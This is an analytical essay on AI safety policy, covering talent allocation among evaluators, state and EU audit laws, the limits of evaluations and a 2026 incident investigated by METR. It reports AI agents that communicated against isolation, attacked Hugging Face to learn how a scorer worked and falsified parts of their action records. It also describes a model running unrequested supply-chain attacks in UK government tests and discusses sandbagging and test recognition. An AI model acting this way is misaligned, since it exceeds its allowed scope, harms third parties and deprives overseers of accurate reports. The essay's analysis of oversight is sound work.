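By Habryka's account, one camp wanted to tell policymakers in 2023 that progress was already too fast and should be slowed, for example by limiting the computing power companies could use. The other camp thought it was too early for that and preferred to get agreement on conditions for a slowdown. Most of the field's resources went to the second plan. Some people founded or joined METR and Apollo to develop the tests, and others worked inside companies or governments to develop the commitments. Habryka called this "the single decision that most affected talent allocation" in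 the AI safety community. He estimated that around 60% of talent and funding moved, and thought the effort had been a huge waste.

Habryka argued that people working in AI policy in 2024 and 2025 should have been telling policymakers that AI poses an existential risk, whereas Alfour did not say what people had been kept from doing. Habryka thought they largely failed to do this because they were busy with evaluations and company commitments. He favoured policies such as making developers liable for harm and stopping the construction of data centres.

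A defender of the company policies, apparently Karnofsky himself, disputed the history. He said that the emphasis on evaluations came before if-then commitments and attracted more resources at almost every point, because evaluations have several possible benefits that don't depend on such commitments. He also thought that most people in AI safety work on neither. Another commenter pointed to the many researchers who study how to detect and reduce misalignment, such as those at the US nonprofit Redwood Research. The commenter thought METR and Apollo had both moved away from the if-then strategy at least a year earlier.

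Habryka accepted that METR had worked on evaluations before the company policies existed, but said that evaluations became fashionable at about the same time as the policies. He had assessed METR and Apollo for grants, and he remembered talking to people who were thinking of joining them. The case for the policies seemed central in those conversations. This is the most direct evidence in the exchange, because it concerns the reasons people gave when they were deciding whether to join. But it is one man's memory of private conversations, and he said he was not overwhelmingly confident of it.

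To justify the word "most", Habryka pointed to the AI companies. He believed that almost half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic and that most of Anthropic's safety efforts in 2024 and 2025 had been oriented around its scaling policy. The defender said this didn't sound "remotely right", and argued that the policy had given much of the safety work a framework but that people would have done that work anyway. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the ratio, and estimated that the policy was responsible for perhaps 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

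That concession weakens his claim more than he acknowledged. If Anthropic has half of the field's safety talent, 15–20% of its work is only 7.5–10% of the field's total. For most of the field to have worked on the agenda, at least 80% of the safety talent outside Anthropic would have had to work on it. Habryka did say that such policies were the main focus of the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2024. But 80% is hard to believe, because Redwood and many other groups were doing different work.

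His claim about the single most influential decision could still be right, since an agenda might account for a fifth of where people went and matter more than anything else. But if Anthropic really employs half of the field, the decision to work at an AI company at all is a stronger candidate.

Some of the disagreement was about which work to count as part of the agenda. The defender complained that Habryka was comparing a narrow project, getting companies and governments to adopt scaling policies, with the whole range of efforts to regulate AI directly. If the agenda includes every evaluation and transparency rule, it is large, but it covers more than the if-then plan that failed. If it includes only work on the commitments, the failure is clearer, but less talent was diverted. Habryka has to use the broad definition to show that the agenda diverted a lot of talent and the narrow one to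 show that it failed.

### Where METR's staff came from

Barnes, METR's head, said in the discussion that METR had not taken much of the community's talent. She thought only two or three of its employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. She said she tracks this when hiring because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work.

A commenter who read through METR's staff list disagreed. He recognised about half the names as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and named 14 who would probably have been working on a related project if METR didn't exist. Barnes went through the 14 one by one and accepted only a handful as former technical safety workers. The rest included people who had come straight from university, left a doctorate part-way through, or worked on grants and policy.

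Barnes thought that METR had drawn far fewer people away from technical safety than Anthropic had. She named 30 people at Anthropic who she believed had years of experience in the field, though she expected to be wrong about two or so. Someone else in the thread agreed that METR had not significantly reduced the supply of such people and that Anthropic had reduced it a great deal. Since that discussion, METR has hired at least one prominent technical safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood Research.

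The opportunity cost to campaigns, however, depends more on the people Barnes set aside because their backgrounds weren't technical. They are more plausible campaigners than former technical researchers, few of whom would have become lobbyists. They included METR's policy director, a former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, and a man who had spent seven years at Longview Philanthropy, another AI safety funder. Barnes's critics also made this point, and one considered people who can communicate, run projects and found organisations far more valuable to the field than another technical researcher.

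But her critics named no METR employee who had been about to join a campaign for binding rules. "A related project" could have been a grantmaker, a think tank or a company safety team. In her appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that METR must pay for staff who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies. That is plausible for engineers who understand how companies train their models. If she is right, many of METR's technical staff would go to OpenAI and Anthropic if it closed.

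### What evidence would show displacement

A researcher could investigate whether evaluations drew people away from campaigning by asking staff at METR and Apollo, soon after they accepted their jobs, which other offers they had and what they would have done without this one. Finding out what rejected applicants did instead would be even more useful, because it would show what similar people do when the job isn't available. If many of them went into advocacy, evaluations have probably drawn staff away from campaigning, but not if most went to AI companies or other research.

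Nobody in the exchange under Karnofsky's post cited such a survey. One commenter said many people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen many claims like this but surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had made plans based on those promises.

A comment under the essay for donors suggests why evaluators might not be taking staff from campaigners. A would-be campaigner in Britain, with five or six years of experience in advocacy and lobbying and good contacts in government, reported seeing only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in the previous six to twelve months. If there are more willing campaigners than paid posts, an engineer who joins an evaluator does not leave a campaign short of a lobbyist. This is a single case, and skilled people might create posts by founding campaigns. But it fits Green-Lowe's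 experience of a group that had advocates but no money to keep them.

The best evidence on whether evaluations drew money away from campaigning would be funders' records of which applications they ranked just below the last one they funded, and what they would otherwise have done with the money. The refusals Green-Lowe received don't show this. Funders may have chosen an evaluator or some other research project over his group, or they may have been unwilling to fund it regardless of the alternatives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would be a good place to look, because it could have faced a choice between evaluations and advocacy. It has recommended grants to METR, and a commenter under the donors' essay named it as one of the few big funders willing to support advocacy on extinction risk.

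There is fairly good evidence that evaluators attracted people from elsewhere in AI safety, but the evidence that those people, or the donors' money, would otherwise have gone to campaigns for binding rules consists mainly of Habryka's recollections and inferences from staff biographies. That is enough to take the possibility seriously, especially for METR's policy staff and managers, but too little to estimate the size of any loss.

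Version 3 of Anthropic's policy also provides a rough test. If hopes for if-then commitments kept people and donors with evaluators, some should have started to leave once the main example of those commitments had collapsed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, instead describes strong interest from candidates and generous support from donors. METR had hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, given contractors full-time jobs, and recruited operations and policy staff, including the founder of a nonprofit.

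METR wrote the report for its donors, and four months is a short time. The growth fits the defender's view that evaluations attract people for reasons unrelated to company promises. It also fits Habryka's view that evaluators went back to informing policymakers and the public when the promises looked weak, and kept the people the promises had attracted. If Habryka is right, a mistaken plan can keep people out of campaigning even after its supporters have abandoned it, because the employees like their jobs and the organisation has found other work for them.

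## Do evaluations achieve anything without laws that act on the results?

Alfour's case against evaluations in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* starts from two factual claims. He said that no regulation requires outside audits or action on worrying results. He also believed that outside testing had never blocked, postponed or constrained a model before release. Both claims need rechecking because, since he wrote the essay, Illinois and California have passed new laws and OpenAI has held back models after testing.

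### What the laws demand

An outside evaluation of an AI model shows something about what the model can do, while an outside compliance audit shows whether the company followed its own procedures. The audit is like a financial audit, which checks a firm's accounts without judging its products. A law can require compliance audits and still leave all testing of the model to the company.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must generally assess their own risks and publish how they manage them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois modelled its law largely on those two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). In July 2026, it went further and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway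 and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California followed in September with two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

| Law | Must the company assess its models? | Must an outsider test or audit? | What must follow from a bad result? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Not routinely, but the European Commission may run its own evaluation | Nothing automatic; the Commission may ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
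| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, if the company signs | Yes, with exceptions | The company promises to go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable | From August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | Whatever the company's own framework promises | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | Whatever the company's own framework promises | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance, not of the model | Whatever the company's own framework promises | January 2028 |
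| California SB 813 | No | No | Nothing | State criteria for auditors due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | No, but auditors must register | Nothing | January 2029 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous and how it reduces the danger. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their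 results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the Act doesn't set a minimum level of outside involvement.

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons until certain safeguards are ready. Testers find that a new model gives such help, and the company releases it without those safeguards. The state's Attorney General can sue the company for breaking its framework. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the company had made a weaker promise, it could have released the same model without breaking this law, provided it published the test results and misled nobody about them.

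A company can also change its promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it published the new policy and explained the change, which is roughly what Illinois will require. The Act thus gives if-then commitments some legal force but lets the companies write them. It may even encourage companies to promise less so that they have fewer commitments to break.

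The Act contains one outright prohibition. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's addresses, owners and contact details, not test results.

The auditor will see unredacted documents, though the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. These last two rules partly address Apollo's worry that companies would choose lenient auditors. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and it can hire a different one the next year.

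To change a company's decision, a penalty has to outweigh what the company gains by ignoring the test. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage, of which the company expects to pay $100 million, while holding it back would cost the company $300 million in lost sales. A company that cared only about money would release the model even if testers had proved it dangerous. A penalty of more than $200 million would change its decision, but $1 million would not. Real companies also care about their reputation, their staff and sometimes the harm itself, so a small penalty that comes with a public lawsuit may do more than this calculation suggests.

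California's two new laws don't make any test compulsory. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide, by January 2028, how auditors can be officially designated as "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire one or undergo an audit as a condition of releasing a model. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies may still want an audit because a court can consider it when someone claims an AI system caused harm, though it would not settle the case.

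California's AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, or audit a company if they have ties that would compromise their independence. If California later requires audits, it will already have rules for auditors.

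European officials have more power. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Under Articles 92 and 93, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the results are bad, the Commission can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though it isn't obliged to. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

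Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter requires outside evaluations. Signatories may skip these if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator without finding one. They also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves.

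For companies that sign it, the EU Code meets Apollo's condition of outside audits, and Illinois will meet a weaker version in 2028. No law in the table fully meets the other condition, that a worrying result must lead to action, although the EU has given officials the power to act. Alfour's statement that "There is no such regulation" was therefore too strong about Europe. It is more accurate about the United States, where state laws let each company decide in its own framework what happens after a bad result.

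### Have tests stopped a release?

GPT-6 Astra is a clear case of a company restricting a model because of what it could do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability under its own safety policy (*Path to Astra*). It said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026). The version it began releasing on 3 September refuses advanced hacking requests.

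OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

These cases show that testing can change a release, but they don't refute Alfour, who was writing about outside evaluations and about companies being forced to act on them. OpenAI ran the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and made both decisions itself. Anthropic similarly applied its own policy to its own judgment of the risk when it turned on stronger protections in May 2025.

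However, SB 53 has made the distinction between a company's choice and its legal duty less sharp by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards for a model at the Critical level, releasing Astra without them could have broken California law. But OpenAI wrote the framework and decided which level Astra had reached, so the law could hold the company to its own judgment but did not provide an independent one.

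Outside testers did examine Astra before its release. UK AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and ran the model in a simulation. In 29.2% of runs, without being asked, the model completed a supply-chain attack (breaking into a target through software it relies on) against targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The Next Web reported these results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

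UK AISI may have given OpenAI its findings earlier, and OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards in response, but outsiders would find it hard to tell. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* quotes an interview in which METR's head said she wouldn't describe the group's work up to then as meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal permission to raise an alarm. Alfour takes this as evidence that evaluators lack power. The confidentiality agreements also make it hard to check his claim that evaluators never changed a release, because a company could fix a problem quietly and the evaluator could not say so.

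Outside results can also reduce risk without affecting a release. If a bank improves its defences because of the official advice that accompanied the Zero Energy results, it is safer whatever OpenAI does. The best reason to think evaluations can achieve something without laws is that people other than the developer can act on the results. This works for hacking, because potential victims can defend themselves, but less well for a danger that only the developer can prevent, such as losing control of a model during training.

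### Access by invitation

In September 2026, two AI companies committed to closer outside scrutiny without a law requiring it. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

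Embedded evaluators could watch a model while the company trains it, whereas UK AISI got a few days with GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before launch. Earlier access would be especially useful for detecting dangers that arise before release. But a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. How much they can achieve depends largely on who chooses them, whether they may publish without the company's permission, and what the company must do if they object.

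On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

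The accord and the Illinois law both combine an outside auditor with the company's own controls. Under the Illinois law, though, a company will have to publish the auditor's report and will face a fine if it skips the audit. Illinois will let companies follow federal rules or guidance instead, but only if these require equivalent audits.

### What tests cannot show

A legislature could go further and make every release depend on an outside evaluation. It would then have to decide what to do when a model passes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a pass proves much less than people tend to assume. They wrote the paper at MIRI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but their technical points don't depend on that position.

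A failed test rarely shows that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may not have brought out everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions that surround a model), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

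Chance can mislead testers too. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving a task on each run will fail ten runs in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). More runs reduce this uncertainty, but testers still won't know what the model could have done with better scaffolding. A perfect score also leaves the limit of a model's ability unknown. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, so testers can't tell from that result how much harder a network would have to be to keep it out.

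Testers usually measure a proxy, a safer or simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one. Failing the proxy is reassuring only if a model that can't do the proxy also can't do the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), points out that an unexpected route to the goal breaks this link. Something similar happened in Zero Energy, where the router mistake gave the models a shortcut. The testers learned about the shortcut because it helped the models succeed. A model that fails a test might find a shortcut later, when nobody is testing it.

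When the danger is misuse by people, evaluators only have to find more of what a model can do than attackers could. They can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose much of that advantage if attackers steal the model. A model that acts against its makers is a harder problem, because it might use abilities that no human has learned how to bring out.

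Testing today's model is also an unreliable guide to the next one. Developers look for precursor abilities, weaker skills they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and hope that the gap between the two will give them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap may be shorter than the time between tests, or that a single improvement may produce both abilities together. UK AISI had no warning from precursor abilities on Zero Energy in 2026, and even with a test that gives partial credit, a regulator can't predict which model will be the first to get all the way through a harder network.

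A model may behave differently when it detects a test. It might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can try to counter this by training the model to show its full ability, but that training requires examples of the ability, and testers have none for a kind of attack that no human has invented.

Evaluators can also set up "honeypots", situations in which the model could do harm and apparently get away with it. Misbehaviour in a honeypot is important evidence about a model, as when GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in UK AISI's simulation. Good behaviour could mean that the model is trustworthy or that it recognised the test.

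For some dangers, a test at the end of training comes too late, because the company could lose control of the model during training or while using it internally. Illinois partly recognises this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments they make of the risks from internal use. The companies still carry out these assessments themselves.

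Barnett and Thiergart still see a role for evaluations in regulation. In *Declare and Justify* they propose that developers list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts review the justifications. The law would halt development if tests revealed too much danger, or if the developer could not justify its assumptions. This would answer Alfour's complaint about the burden of proof, because gaps in knowledge would count against the developer.

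The rule would also be very strict. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for models that act on their own. A regulator who applied the rule faithfully might therefore have to stop most work on the most advanced systems. People who want a ban on superintelligence may welcome that, but the rule would be about as hard to pass as a ban.

In a reply to *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Alfour's critic GenericModel envisioned a more gradual path, comparing AI with medicines, which Americans could once sell without proving anything. Regulation grew in stages until, in 1962, the US government required manufacturers to show that a drug was both safe and effective before selling it. GenericModel credited public outcry over a particular disaster and the groundwork laid by earlier laws. But drug companies can run clinical trials that supply reasonable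 evidence of safety, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that AI developers have no comparable test for a model that might act on its own.

### Is a poor test better than none?

The usual reply is that policymakers will make decisions anyway, and without evaluations they would have even less information. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, describes both trusting evaluations and ignoring them as mistakes. He has helped lead an effort to agree on better evaluation practices, so he has an interest in the field's future, but he is frank about its problems. Results can vary with the version of the model, the wording of the prompt and the software around it. Newer models may have seen the answers in training. A law that set a fixed pass mark would face all of these problems.

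Manheim also concedes much of Alfour's point. He writes that information is, in a formal sense, worthless if it changes nobody's actions, so companies need internal policies or legal requirements that specify how to act on a result. Unlike Alfour, he accepts that a company's own policy can make a test valuable. The decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra support him, though a company can rewrite a policy when it becomes inconvenient.

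Barnett and Thiergart are closer to Manheim's view than their list of failures might suggest. They think testing should probably go ahead even when nobody can justify its assumptions, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a model is safe.

A clean test result can lower an official's estimate of the risk without proving that a model is safe. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the available test catches 60% of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4%, because out of every 100 such models, 94 would pass and 4 of those would be dangerous.

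An official who will accept a 5% risk can now reasonably allow the release, which she would have refused without the test. If she will accept only 2%, she should still refuse. But if she takes the pass as proof of safety, she will allow a release that she would have stopped without the test.

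## Do evaluations help or hinder the campaign for binding rules?

Current laws seldom force a developer to act on a bad test result, and campaigners want laws that do. Evaluators might help them by building a test that a law could require, or by publishing results that frighten officials. Alfour thinks evaluators make tougher laws less likely. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company, and METR's investigation of the attack gave both sides a real case to argue about.

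### Does somebody have to build the test first?

One commenter under Alfour's essay called regulation a chicken-and-egg problem because lawmakers struggle to pass a rule when nobody has worked out the technical details of applying it. They could create an agency with broad powers, like the US Food and Drug Administration, and let it invent the tests later. But the commenter thought this would take more political will and might produce a slow, useless bureaucracy. Another commenter added that once evaluators exist, the law only has to make companies work with them.

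Proposals in the US Congress partly support this. *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Henrys) described three from July 2026, two of which came within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the attack. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

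| Proposal | What it would do | Does it depend on tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner's proposal, July | Make companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release | Yes, by a government agency |
| House audit bill, July | Require independent security audits by auditors whom the Commerce Department has accredited | It depends on outside audits, which may include tests |
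| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Let federal officials order a company to shut down a model that endangers lives or the economy | Not in advance, but officials must recognise the danger |
| Senate draft, September | Give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws | Probably, because officials need grounds for blocking a model |
| Sanders and Casar's bills, September | Pause advanced development until a new federal department has staff and safety rules, and ban superintelligence | Not for the pause |

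Warner's proposal and the audit bill fit the commenters' argument, since Congress could hardly require an examination that nobody knew how to carry out. But neither relies on donor-funded evaluators. Warner would use an intelligence agency, and Senator Maria Cantwell wants the National Laboratories and other federal experts to lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Donors might still speed up the work by funding methods that federal testers later adopt.

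Sanders and Casar's pause could be applied without testing models. The House version would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of their capabilities. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend such thresholds as perhaps the only workable stand-in until governments can evaluate models well.

The ban would be harder to apply without tests. The House bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Before punishing anyone for building a system, officials would have to decide whether it fits that definition.

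Evaluators can also advise lawmakers. GenericModel believed that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting AI laws passed and implemented, but gave no example. METR provides technical support to the European AI Office, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This support helps officials apply an existing law.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute combines the two kinds of work. It has a director of US policy and supports compulsory audits for all developers of the most advanced models, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Senator John Hickenlooper's priorities for the next Congress included third-party evaluation requirements. Neither report shows that the institute persuaded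 him. Auditors would also gain business from a law requiring audits, a conflict of interest that Apollo admitted in its theory of change.

### How METR investigated the attack

Hugging Face is a platform where developers store and share AI software. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat.

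*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale.

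OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to 26 June to 13 July. That left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for fixing the problem. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free model access. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, except for the broad terms of the arrangement.

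The company first invited the three investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, said the team learned only on the last day about the complex way the agents organised themselves, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The two days first offered would not have been enough to find this out.

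The team also had more material than it could read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught one.

### What Congress did with the findings

METR published on 26 August, too late to have prompted the July proposals. Reuters (2026) reported on the Kill Switch Act and the audit bill on 23 July, and Warner made his proposal before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The attack itself, or concerns that lawmakers already had, must have prompted these proposals.

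METR's report had a clearer effect on a Senate investigation. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI a letter demanding documents. He cited the investigators' findings on how many agents took part and how they coordinated, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). He also wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the test continue, although the investigators had not established when the company found out.

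Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, noted that Hawley also used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. Two researchers had warned that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were being reckless and that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Alfour prefers to warn plainly about extinction, and Hawley apparently found both such warnings and the investigators' details useful.

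The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists the heads of METR and Apollo first among the witnesses at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked the government and companies to tell the public more about what the most advanced models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reported that several senators backed his call for more public reporting of incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

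The disagreement was partly about China. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quoted Senator Joni Ernst saying that if America paused, "we're not going to see China pause". Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked. More alarming test results from an American model would do little to settle that argument. Campaigners would need evidence about what Beijing would do, or a plan for getting it to agree.

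After the attack, METR had asked AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Others used the findings to call for laws. Common Dreams reported that two experts, Arnold and Llerena, wanted Congress to create a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside groups such as METR. A Common Dreams opinion article, *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, used the findings to argue for legal limits on what agents may access, mandatory reporting of serious incidents and independent evaluation before release.

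It is hard to say how much all this depended on METR. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, which covered the whole two months of the incident in less depth and admitted that a group of agents had attacked without authorisation. Without METR, Congress would still have known about the attack, but would have had fewer details of how the agents tried to hide what they did and no account from outside investigators to compare with OpenAI's.

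Voters also had other reasons to care about AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from November's midterm elections in which 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Some of those voters were probably thinking of electricity bills. In early December, AP still described federal guardrails as something Democrats would attempt after taking control of Congress, with President Trump hostile to anything that might hinder the industry.

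The link between an evaluator and the head of government is easier to see in Britain, where Burnham quoted UK AISI's letter when he called for a G20 agreement. But the letter was about where AI abilities could be heading, so his quoting it is better evidence that officials listen to the institute's experts than that any particular test influenced them. A G20 agreement would also need enforcement to count as a binding rule.

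### What evaluators give up for access

Alfour says insiders told him that they could not criticise AI companies publicly without losing access to models. Nobody can check this anonymous claim, but a footnote in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack contains a milder admission. The investigators wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said these concerns affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

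OpenAI also commented on the text, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Such edits could matter politically even if every fact remained, because a senator's aide with ten minutes to read a 91-page report will probably remember what it emphasises.

GenericModel wanted critics to judge evaluators by their conduct, and by that standard METR did fairly well. It published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, disclosed the terms it had accepted, and sent its president to testify before a senator who was investigating the company. The investigators also wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, though readers can't verify this.

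Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, publicly criticised the inquiry's terms even though Redwood had supplied one of the three investigators. He told reporters that the inquiry covered only a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems was probably better evidence of how serious the incident was.

The restrictions also gave Hawley an argument against OpenAI. He complained that the investigators could not query the unreleased model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. A commenter under METR's report blamed OpenAI for the terms and suggested that the law should force companies to admit investigators after serious enough incidents. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said in The Indian Express that outsiders can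 inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, although their makers care about intellectual property too.

If evaluators depend too much on companies, the obvious remedy is a law that gives evaluators a right of access. Closing METR would also have ended its dependence, but it would have left Congress with only OpenAI's account and whatever journalists could find. Alfour would reply that an investigation on the company's terms makes the company look more open than it is. That seems to have happened to some extent, since OpenAI praised the collaboration as an important precedent, but the Senate still investigated the company.

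### Who has to prove what?

Alfour complained that evaluators shift the burden of proof from companies to the public. GenericModel answered that the public has that burden anyway in common-law countries, because AI stays unregulated until someone persuades legislators to act.

GenericModel and Alfour were talking about different burdens. Campaigners must persuade a legislature to pass any law, however strict, but the law can then make companies prove that their products are safe, as American drug law does. Sanders and Casar's bills would partly do this, because they would halt development until the new department had set safety rules, without anyone having to show that a particular model was dangerous. GenericModel's answer is about persuading the legislature, so it mostly doesn't address Alfour's complaint about what the law should require.

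Evaluators can help persuade a legislature to act and still do harm if the resulting law is too weak. Suppose voters demand action on AI, and Congress passes a law that requires tests but lets companies carry on regardless of the results. Some of the pressure for a stricter law would probably disappear. But the new law might also create inspectors, records and a habit of oversight that make a stricter law easier to pass later. GenericModel expected the second outcome, with the rules growing stricter in stages.

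The difficulty is how long the stages would take. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the senators that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. At the same hearing, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Illinois' compulsory audits begin that same year. If these forecasts are right, a legislature that starts with disclosure and waits for experience may not have time to pass a second law.

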